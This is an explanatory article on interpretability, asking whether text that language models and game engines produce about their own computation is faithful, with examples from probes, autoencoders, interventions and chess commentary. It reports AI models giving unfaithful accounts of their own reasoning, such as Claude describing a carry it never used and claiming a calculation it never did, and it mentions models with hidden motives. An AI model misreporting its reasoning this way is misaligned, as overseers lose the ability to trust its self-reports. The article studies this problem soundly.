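# Does Generated Text Reflect a Model's Internal States? Faithful and Merely Plausible Explanations

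## What does it mean for a model's words to reflect its computation?

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It computes with long lists of numbers, and people can learn almost nothing by looking at them. So they generate text to explain the computation, such as commentary on a chess program's move, a chatbot's account of how it reached an answer, or an English description of the numbers themselves. This text can be fluent and sensible but still describe the computation incorrectly. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what networks learn and why they behave as they do, includes the problem of working out when such text is true and how to check it.

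Much of the evidence comes from language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the list, so the list at a given layer equals the token's original encoding plus everything the layers up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The list at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or activation. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output, and the model makes a new one for every token it writes.

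### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel routes. In a low-precision route, components that respond to "something near 36" and "something near 60" feed a component for sums near 92. Another route uses only the last digits, and a kind of memorised table turns a 6 and a 9 into "the sum ends in 5". The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which the model writes.

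The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They also traced this conversation and found that the same components as before had produced the 95.

The arithmetic in that reply is correct, but the reply is a poor description of what the tracing found. The part about 6 and 9 has some basis, since the model does seem to have memorised the sums of single digits. The carried 1 and the separate column of tens appear nowhere in the trace. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas it learned to add because training adjusted its internal numbers until the answers came out right, so nothing forced its explanations to match its method.

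The tracing runs on a substitute network that has more readable parts but copies the original imperfectly, and the team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The lack of a carry in the trace therefore does not prove that the model has none. However, the team also tested the digit table in the real model, in a passage where it was completing the year of a journal citation. Replacing the entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the output from 1995 to 1998. Consistent with this, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that a range of other models have groups of neurons that each control a single digit of the result. Overall, the two-route account is well supported, while the only evidence for the schoolbook account is the model's own explanation.

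### Plausible and faithful

Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. "I carried the 1" is highly plausible and, as far as anyone can tell, unfaithful. A fluent but false description of this kind is called a confabulation.

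An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then attaches similar ones to a model's decisions. The generator is trained to sound like those people, and its training includes no check of how the model decided. They suggest that the worst outcome may be a judge seeing a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reading a convincing explanation, and believing that it gives the actual basis for the prediction.

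Asking people to rate explanations can measure only plausibility, because the raters do not know how the model reached its decision. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if they did, they would not need the explanation. If a hundred teachers had to choose between "I carried the 1" and "I guessed about 92 and knew it ended in 5", most would probably prefer the first, but their agreement would only be evidence of what teachers find plausible. Scoring an explanation by its similarity to one that a person wrote has the same defect, because the person describes how they think the problem *should* be solved. This is especially unhelpful when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation would have to include the model's mistake.

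Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs also fails to establish that the explanations are faithful, though it looks more objective. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights input words as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better. The highlights are useful because they correlate with accuracy, even though every one is false as an account of what the system relied on.

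Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, find that most studies still assess plausibility by human ratings or by comparison with human explanations. They note that the result depends on who is rating. For example, technical vocabulary that impresses a layperson may seem like nonsense to a doctor. They also cite experiments in which people found a language model's explanations persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

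Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so it will mislead somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. In the addition reply, the remark about the ones digits is more accurate than the remark about carrying, so a single yes or no for the whole reply would be too crude.

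### True of the board, true of the program

A chess program might move its rook to an open file and output the comment "the rook takes control of the open file". Anyone can confirm this by looking at the board. But the program may have chosen the move because its search found that every alternative loses a pawn six moves later, with open files playing no part in the choice. If so, the comment describes the board accurately but gives the wrong reason for the move.

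Text can also be false of the board but true of the network. Suppose the network has misread the position and its hidden state encodes a bishop where there is none. Text reporting that bishop would help someone trying to understand a blunder more than an accurate description of the board would. From here on, "grounded text" means text whose content depends on the internal states of the target model (the system it describes) and is true of them. The definition requires dependence because a commentator who never looked inside the model could guess the right reason by luck.

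Published work often blurs this distinction because "faithful" has a second meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness to the user's input from faithfulness to the model's internal decision process. Many studies of invented facts measure the first kind. A summary that sticks closely to its source document is faithful in that sense but may reveal nothing about how the model wrote it.

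In chess, too, a good-sounding explanation doesn't always come with a good move. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had language models choose and explain moves in 200 endgame puzzles. In rook endings, explanations that used the expected vocabulary made the model's chosen move easier to guess from the text, but the moves matched the puzzle's solution less often (9% versus 14%). Her tests compare explanations with behaviour and don't measure what happened inside the models.

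### Three things a claim can be about

A single paragraph of explanation often mixes claims that need quite different evidence. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates truths about the input, truths that the hidden state settles, and truths about the whole forward pass. For the addition case, examples might be:

- The user asked for the sum of 36 and 59.
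- At this layer, the hidden state contains the information that the sum ends in 5.
- The model wrote a 5 because it looked up the pair 6 and 9.

The claim about the input is easy to check against the conversation. But a correct description of the conversation is weak evidence of having read the hidden state, because someone with only the transcript could have written it. The description may also be wrong about the state, which need not preserve every detail of the input.

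The transcript is no longer enough to check claims about what the hidden state contains. Denamganaï's criterion is that a hidden state settles a claim if the claim holds for *every* forward pass that would produce that same state. Nobody can check all of those passes, so researchers use indirect methods. The most common is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from the hidden state. Barez and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may succeed by computing the fact from other information in the state, and that a probe's failure does not show the fact is absent.

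Claims about process are even harder, because a network can hold information that it never uses. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) say in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, an explanation is faithful when it gives a state the role that the state actually plays in producing the output. Showing this normally takes an intervention, which means changing the hidden state and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

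Carrying in addition is a good example of the difficulty. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Probes could decode the carries from the model's hidden states. Dalton then tried to flip a carry between 0 and 1 in problems where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. One method learned which part of the hidden state to swap between two problems. Out of 64 test pairs, it produced the predicted answer once in the earliest version and eight times in the final one. Copying whole hidden states at eight consecutive tokens never produced the predicted answer.

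So there is decent support for the claim that this model's hidden states contain the carry, but very little for the claim that the model uses the carry to get the answer. The second claim has not been refuted either, since Dalton notes that the computation may be spread over many places or that the interventions may have targeted the wrong ones. A failed intervention therefore leaves a process claim unresolved, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on it. The claims that people who oversee AI systems care about most, such as what a model plans or intends, are process claims.

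### Where the text comes from

Text about a language model's computation has three main sources, and they differ in what the writer of the text could have known.

A verbalizer is a model that takes a hidden state of another model, the target, and describes it or answers questions about it in words. The 2026 debates centre on the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, a model that turns the description back into a hidden state, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original. Verbalizers are appealing because they could provide privileged information, meaning facts about the target model that its internal states reveal but its input and output do not. However,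 a verbalizer is itself a capable language model and can fill gaps with good guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

Asking the model itself is the easiest option, and it produced the explanation about carrying the 1. Barez and colleagues trace confabulation in such reports to training that rewards fluent, helpful text without checking the reports against the model's internals. Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That seems too strong, because attention layers in most current language models carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, so traces of how the model computed "95" could still be available when it writes its explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025)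 reports that a model fine-tuned to describe its own internal workings does so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. Reports from models without such training are weak evidence, but this may be partly because the models lack that training.

People are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants didn't notice and explained a choice they had not made. The researchers could tell because they had a record of the original choice that didn't depend on the participants' explanations. In the 36 plus 59 example, the trace of the model's internals played the same role.

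A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can affect that answer because every token becomes input to the forward passes that follow. The remark about carrying could not have helped produce the 95 because it came afterward. Dalton found that reasoning written by the final version of Olmo led to more correct sums even when earlier versions read it and gave the answer. But useful reasoning is not necessarily a complete or accurate record of the computation, since the model may also reach its answer in ways it never writes down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched intermediate steps that researchers could find inside the model. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers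 found no sign of one.

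## How can a statement about a hidden state be tested?

Imagine a chess program small enough to check by hand. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers, (a, b). The number a counts the pieces aimed at the enemy king, and b is 1 if that king is exposed and 0 if safe. The program gives attacking a score of 2a + 0b and attacks whenever the score is above 5. In the current position the state is (3, 1), so the score is 6 and the program attacks. A text generator attached to the program then outputs "I attacked because the king was exposed".

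This is false, because the formula multiplies b by zero. Nobody can find a large network's reasons by inspecting its formula in this way, so researchers use tests that each check something narrower than whether the stated reason is true. The false sentence about the king does well on these tests.

### Could the text have come from the input alone?

A text-only baseline is the easiest test to run. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) give a verbalizer the target model's hidden states and a question, such as which currency a country uses, and score its answers. Then they give the same kind of model the question and the target's input text, without the hidden states. If the scores match, the questions did not require privileged information from the hidden states.

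A verbalizer that only ties with the baseline may still have used the hidden states. It might have extracted the currency from them, or extracted only the country and supplied the currency from its own training. Beating the baseline is better evidence that the text depends on the target's internals. Li and colleagues also test cases in which the target and the verbalizer have learned different facts, to find out which model's knowledge an answer reflects.

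In the chess example, anyone looking at the board can see the exposed king, so a commentator with no access to (3, 1) could write the same sentence. The baseline would be more informative if the program had misread the board and set b to 1 when the king was safe. A text that mentioned an exposed king would then probably have come from the hidden state. But the text would still give a false reason for the attack, because b has no effect on the move.

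### Changing the input

A counterfactual edit changes one aspect of the input to test whether the behaviour changes. Suppose someone adds a pawn that shelters the king but does not affect the three attackers. The state becomes (3, 0), the score is still 6, and the program still attacks. This is strong evidence against the stated reason, obtained without access to the program's internals. The edit must change only that one aspect, though. If the new pawn also blocks one attacker, the state becomes (2, 0), the score falls to 4, and the program stops attacking, which would seem to confirm the false explanation.

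*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates such experiments on language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misdescribed a short function for generating random numbers. It said that the inputs 10 and 2 would give values from 2 to 9, but the code gives 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Other names that suggested a range also triggered the error, while neutral ones suppressed it. This is good evidence that the names misled the model. Karvonen and colleagues present such explanations only as claims about behaviour, which leave open how the network computed its answer.

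An explanation should also help people to predict what a model will do on inputs they haven't seen. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The test has four steps:

- Collect the model's answer to a question and its explanation.
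- Generate related questions, and keep those whose answers the explanation implies.
- Have people infer the model's answer to each one.
- Ask the model, and compare.

Precision is the fraction of these questions on which the inferred answer matches the real one. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions, so an explanation scores higher if it supports predictions about a wide range of cases.

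GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork. But it said pork belly is not hard to find there, although its explanation implies the opposite. Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of predictions based on a model's explanation that match its actual answers. Across two tasks with two possible answers per question, precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make those explanations more predictive.

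An explanation can score low even when it accurately describes the rule a model uses. A model might apply the rule "omnivores can use chopsticks" but not conclude that pigs can, because it doesn't class pigs as omnivores. Chen and colleagues tell their readers to fill such gaps with human knowledge, so this would count as a failed prediction.

A high score can also be misleading, because readers might have predicted the answers without any explanation. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as prediction accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes this comparison by having people predict before and after they see the explanation. An explanation can improve predictions and still be false. If exposed kings nearly always come with three attackers, someone who believes the false chess explanation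 will predict the program's moves very well.

### Is this only self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests on inputs and outputs measure whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, which they call self-consistency, and not faithfulness. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A network might produce its answer and its explanation by different processes, and the two could agree even if the explanation didn't describe how the network reached the answer. A model with a hidden motive could also give explanations consistent with its answers.

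In the addition example from the previous section, carrying the 1 and combining "about 92" with "ends in 5" both give 95. If both methods work properly, they give the same sum for every pair of numbers, so changing the numbers can't reveal which one the model uses. The model's answers would reveal the method only if they included a mistake typical of one method.

Parcalabescu and Frank also compared existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks. On one task, the share of LLaMA-2-7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some of these tests examine reasoning written before the answer and others explanations written afterward, so they needn't agree exactly, but it seems unlikely that they all measure the same property. GPT-2, a much weaker model, mostly scored close to 0% or 100% on the tests of reasoning written before the answer. Its answers rarely change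 after an edit, so it passes tests that require the answer to stay the same and fails those that require it to change.

"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" proposes CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. CC-SHAP examines the model's workings more directly than a comparison of outputs does, but the paper still classifies it as a measure of self-consistency.

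Input tests are still worth running because failing one is informative, even if passing one is not. If the program still attacks when the king is sheltered, that is evidence against its stated reason, though a backup reason could have taken over. Many useful explanations are also claims about which parts of the input mattered, and input tests can check these directly. For example, renaming the parameters tests the claim that "the parameter names caused the error". An explanation can also be correct even if separate processes produced it and the answer, just as a historian can correctly explain a decision without having taken part in it. But Parcalabescu and Frank are right that agreement between outputs cannot show whether an explanation matches the computation.

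Chen and colleagues have some evidence that simulatability measures more than fluent writing. When they forced a model to explain the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. However, this test is much easier than detecting a bad reason for the right answer, because the forced explanations supported the opposite answer.

Researchers still use consistency checks to measure faithfulness. For one of its two metrics, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits a model's explanation to support a different answer and shows it to the model in a new session. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that follows any explanation it is given would pass every time, regardless of how it reached its original answer.

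### Probes

To train a probe for the chess program, researchers would record the hidden states for many positions and label each by whether the king is exposed. They would fit the probe to some of these pairs of states and labels, then test it on the rest. The probe only has to read b, so it is always right, which supports the statement "the hidden state encodes an exposed king".

With real networks, a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check that replaces the labels with random ones, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 90% on real labels and 80% on random ones, its selectivity is only 10 points, and the 90% is much weaker evidence about the network than it looks. Simple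 linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones.

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Belinkov reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, making it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. In another experiment, researchers erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model's states. Some properties that probes had decoded well mattered little for the model's word predictions. However, adjusting hidden states with the help of a probe improved one model's handling of subject–verb agreement. So probes sometimes find information that a model uses, but their accuracy alone doesn't show when they have.

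Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. A perfect probe for exposed kings would not show that the program counts attackers.

### Reconstruction

Reconstruction, the basis for training natural language autoencoders, tests a whole description at once. The usual score for how close the rebuilt state comes to the original is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues define as

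FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an original hidden state, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the mean of all the states in the evaluation set. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and always returning the mean, whatever the description, gives 0. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate reach 0.6 to 0.8.

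The chess program might have four equally common states (a, b): (3, 1), (3, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their mean is (2, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 1.25 from it. If a description gives only a, the reconstructor can reproduce a exactly and use the average, 0.5, for b. The squared error is then 0.25, so the FVE is 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8. Including b in the description raises the FVE to 1, even though b never affects a move.

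The mismatch grows if the program stores an exposed king as 10 instead of 1. Describing only b would then give an FVE of 0.96, and describing only a would give 0.04, even though a still determines every move. The score depends on how much a fact contributes to the variation in the numbers, which can be very different from how much it affects behaviour.

The description "Three pieces are aimed at the king, the king is exposed, and I attacked because it was exposed" contains both numbers, so a reconstructor can rebuild (3, 1) perfectly even though the stated reason is false. As Šekrst and Geld argue, reconstruction requires a description to *identify* a state, but not to describe correctly what the state does. A false clause lowers the score only if its wording moves the rebuilt state away from the original. Researchers can flip single claims and see how the score changes, but the score still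 measures distance between states. The description doesn't even have to be readable, since the code "3-1" would work just as well.

### Intervention

Setting b to 0 in the chess program's hidden state, without changing the input, leaves the score at 6, and the program still attacks. Setting a to 0 lowers the score to 0, and the program no longer attacks. A probe can therefore decode the exposed king from the state, and this information helps to rebuild the state, but the explanation "I attacked because the king was exposed" is false because the exposed king did not cause the attack.

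Barez and colleagues distinguish between the necessity and sufficiency of a component, both of which an intervention can measure. Necessity is the share of the original performance that is lost when researchers replace the component with a reference value. If the score measures performance, replacing b with 0 leaves the score at 6, so b has a necessity of 1 − 6/6 = 0. Replacing a with 0 lowers the score from 6 to 0, so a has a necessity of 1 − 0/6 = 1. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when researchers keep the component and replace everything else.

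Necessity depends on the choice of reference value. Replacing a with its average of 2 leaves a score of 4, so its necessity drops from 1 to one third. Backup routes can also hide a number's effect. Suppose the score were the larger of 2a and 6b. At (3, 1) both terms equal 6, so removing either number alone changes nothing. Each has a necessity of zero, yet either one is sufficient for the full score. From a removal experiment alone, we would wrongly conclude that neither number matters.

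Damaging a network almost anywhere can change its output, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of removing a chosen component with the effect of removing random components of the same size. They also recommend checking whether unrelated behaviours change. A more demanding test is to swap part of the hidden state between two inputs and see whether the output changes in the way the explanation predicts.

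To test a written description like this, researchers have to turn it into a change in the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so with a description of Claude Opus 4.6's state partway through a rhyming couplet. They replaced the description's references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, rebuilt a state from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's real state. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

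### Replacing Texas with California

The standard example of intervention comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model produced "Austin". It could have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to an output. To build one, researchers first train a substitute, called a transcoder, for the parts of the network that process each token separately. The transcoder does the same job with components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. People label the features by looking at texts that activate them. For a given prompt, researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They discard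 the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained evidence of a shortcut alongside these two steps.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

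If the "Texas" features were like b in the chess program, this swap would have had no effect, so the result is strong evidence that they help determine which state's capital the model names. It does not show how much of the usual answer comes from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut. Some similar swaps needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, particularly when the replacement was not a US state.

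### Does the graph describe the right model?

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, which could reach the same answers as the original in a different way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of test cases, which excluded the easiest predictions. Each graph includes correction terms that make the outputs match exactly on that prompt, but the substitute could still produce those outputs through a different mechanism.

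They tested the mechanisms by disturbing both models in the same way. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. However, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs predicted the effects of removing features from the real model well, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

The graphs also omit how the model computes its attention patterns, which determine what information moves between tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature marking the correct option but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

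Interventions reduce the problem because researchers observe their effects in the original model. Šekrst and Geld point out that a badly wrong graph would tend to predict effects that never appear. But the features being swapped still belong to the substitute, so the test still partly depends on it. Some of the internal checks also provide less evidence than they appear to, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the earlier layers at their altered values during an intervention, which guarantees that certain direct effects in those layers will agree with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, such as the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

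## How is text produced from the internals of a game-playing program?

Text generators for game-playing programs differ mainly in their input. Some receive only the position and the move, which anyone watching the game can see. Others also receive the program's evaluation of the position, or its hidden states. Two programs can make the same move in the same position for different reasons. If a generator would write the same text about both, that text can't be grounded in either program's internals, however sensible it sounds.

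Most of this work is on chess, and two chess programs, or engines, appear often in it. Stockfish searches through many continuations and scores the positions they lead to. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a neural network. For any position, it outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chances of winning, and it plays extremely well even without searching ahead.

### Text from the position and the move

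Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, generated explanations for a program playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must dodge cars and cross floating logs. They define a rationalization as the explanation a person would probably give for the same behaviour, and they acknowledge that it need not reflect how the program made its decision.

Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to their actions. This gave only 225 pairs, so the researchers turned them into a grammar, a set of rules that produces suitable sentences for each kind of situation. They then trained a translation network to reproduce the grammar's sentences from the layout before the action, the action, and the layout afterward. Depending on how many obstacles the map had, 69% to 80% of the network's sentences matched the right rule, compared with at most 20% for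 always using the most common rule.

This accuracy measures agreement with what people would say. The network never receives the quantities that the program used to choose its action, so it would produce the same sentence for two programs that waited beside the same car for different reasons.

Ehsan and colleagues then showed 53 people videos of three robots doing the same task in the same way. One robot gave rationalizations, another announced its actions ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numerical values for its options. People were most satisfied with the rationalizations and least satisfied with the numbers. One participant felt able to get into the rationalizing robot's mind. But many programs of this type choose whichever action has the highest expected value, so the numbers may have reflected the actual decision more closely than the other two explanations did.

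Chess has far more human commentary to learn from. For *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) collected about 298,000 pairs of moves and comments from a forum where players annotate their games. Their generator receives the move, the attacks on and by the moved piece, and Stockfish's score before and after the move. Stockfish did not play these games, so its score is an external evaluation of a person's move.

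About 31% of the comment sentences give a plan or a rationale, such as "Trying to force a way to eliminate d5 and prevent Bb5". Jhamtani and colleagues left these out because they varied too much for a model to reproduce, and generated only descriptions of moves, judgments of their quality and comparisons with alternatives. People rated the generated descriptions about as correct and fluent as the human ones, but the generated descriptions were mostly claims about the board, which are much easier to get right than claims about why someone moved.

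### Text from the program's output

Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, make part of each comment depend on the chess engine Leela. They tag forum comments with information such as "good", if the comment praises the move, or the alternative move it suggests. They then train a language model to write comments that fit the position, the move and the tags. For a new move, Leela supplies the tags. The system grades the move by how much lower the chance of winning is after it than after Leela's best move.

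If such a comment calls a move a blunder, that judgment comes from Leela's output, but the rest of the sentence may not. In one sample comment, the language model correctly calls a move good, based on Leela's output, but then justifies this with a false statement it made up about which rooks can move.

Lee and colleagues also compared their system with a generator that received no information about the game. For descriptions of moves, most judges preferred the full system in 55 of 100 samples. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 18% of the time, so this is little evidence of a difference. For verdicts on quality the figure was 65%, which makes sense because Leela supplies the verdict. The judges had passed a test of simple chess puzzles, but asking which of two vague comments they prefer is a poor way to detect whether a generator had access to the board.

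Cicero, which Meta's researchers built in 2022 for the negotiation game Diplomacy, also connects text to a program's output. Lee and colleagues describe it as a language model that works with a separate strategic reasoning model. They group it with negotiating programs whose text generators receive the strategic program's decisions or actions. A change of plan can therefore change the message. But messages in Diplomacy are meant to influence other players, so even one that fits the planned move may not explain the calculation behind it.

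### Text from facts the agent has stored

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes HEX-RL, a program that plays text adventures such as Zork and explains its actions using its own records. In these games, a player reads descriptions of places and types commands. As HEX-RL explores, it extracts facts from the descriptions and stores each as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "tree, in, forest".

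The network that chooses commands gives each stored fact an attention weight, which sets how much the fact contributes to the hidden state used to make the choice. The facts with the largest weights become the explanation. Templates put them into words, so "player, has, lamp" becomes "I have lamp". When the agent takes a jewelled egg from a bird's nest in Zork, its explanation is "egg is interactable".

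Two versions of HEX-RL could both take the egg while giving weight to different facts, and their explanations would differ. The explanations therefore depend on internal states, and the templates leave little room for confabulation. However, a large attention weight does not prove that the agent would have acted differently without the fact. The network also receives the game's descriptions by a separate route, which these explanations omit. A direct test would be to delete the fact about the egg and check whether the agent still takes the egg.

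Peng and colleagues asked 40 people to compare these explanations, which consisted of stored facts, with fragments that another attention mechanism had picked out of the game's text. Most preferred the stored facts on all three questions, which covered confidence in the agent, human-likeness and understanding. HEX-RL played nearly as well as the best comparable agent, averaging 28% of the available points across nine games compared with 31%.

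"Egg is interactable" doesn't explain what the egg is for, so HEX-RL also produces explanations that cover a whole game. It searches hundreds of recorded games for steps that tend to occur together. If the agent has always taken the egg before opening it, HEX-RL gives opening the egg as the reason for taking it. A language model trained on transcripts of human play then keeps the steps a person would be likely to make, and a last filter checks for shared objects, places or rewards. Readers found that these explanations clarified the agent's goals. But the explanations combine patterns across many games with a model of human behaviour, so the agent may not have represented opening the egg when it took it.

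### Concepts from hidden states

Leela stores no facts in words, so Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, extract concepts from its hidden states with linear probes. Their method has four steps:

- Stockfish 8, an older version, scores 200,000 positions for concepts such as king safety, mobility and passed pawns.
- For each concept, the top 5% of positions become positive examples and the bottom 5% negative ones.
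- A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups using Leela's hidden state at the last layer before its outputs. This gives a direction, the concept vector, and the dot product of any hidden state with it gives the concept's score.
- For a new move, the system compares the scores before and after. It passes the names of the concepts that changed most to the language model GPT-4o, together with an engine's evaluation and a list of attacks on the board.

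For one queen move, the names were pawns, Black's passed pawns, and White's king safety. GPT-4o wrote that the move supported the advance of Black's passed pawn on c3.

Five strong amateur players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness was 0.36 for GPT-4o alone, 0.43 with the engine's evaluation and 0.60 with the concepts as well. The original forum comments scored 0.62. The share of comments with illegal moves or nonexistent pieces fell from 46% to 20%, but errors about long-term advantage stayed at 28%. The concepts seem to make the language model invent less, but don't seem to improve its judgment of a position.

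It's less clear how much the text depends on Leela. Stockfish 8 can calculate the same concepts directly from the board, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more accurate. They extract the concepts from Leela because an engine may represent knowledge that people have no formula for, and because the extracted concepts could help diagnose its failures. These are good reasons in principle, but all the concepts here come from Stockfish's list. Leela's states therefore add something only where its version of a concept differs from Stockfish's, and the human ratings don't isolate those cases.

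The probes were right 91% of the time on average, but their examples came only from the two extremes of each scale, so they are probably less accurate on ordinary positions. Leela did not choose the moves, which came from the forum's games. Even a terrible move changes the concept scores, so a large change in king safety is much stronger evidence about the move's effects than about anyone's reason for making it.

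### Feeding the hidden state to the generator

A few concept names capture only a small part of the information in a hidden state. Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, had already tried giving the text generator the hidden state itself, along with the engine's estimates of the chances of winning. The generator also receives the move played and the engine's preferred alternative, so that it can compare them. It can comment on plans because it receives a series of further moves that the engine generates by playing against itself.

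They trained the engine and the generator together. The engine's own training minimises

−log p(M | B) + (v − v′)²

where p(M | B) is the probability it gives to the recorded move M in position B, v is its predicted chance of winning, and v′ is the true value. The generator's training minimises −log p(Y | B, M), where Y is the human comment. Because the same hidden state feeds both, errors in the comments also change the engine. Zang and colleagues describe the engine as designed "not only for playing, but also for expressing".

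Joint training makes it easier to generate text from the hidden state, but the state may then hold information that is useful only for imitating forum comments. Text could describe this information correctly even if the information had no effect on the engine's choice of move, as with the exposed king in the previous section's example.

The results don't resolve this, because Zang and colleagues scored the text partly by BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that the text shares with a human comment. Replacing a weak engine with a stronger one raised the score for comments on quality from 16.8 to 18.9 out of 100. The score for comments on plans, the kind closest to giving reasons, fell from 1.07 to 0.99.

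### Verbalization debt

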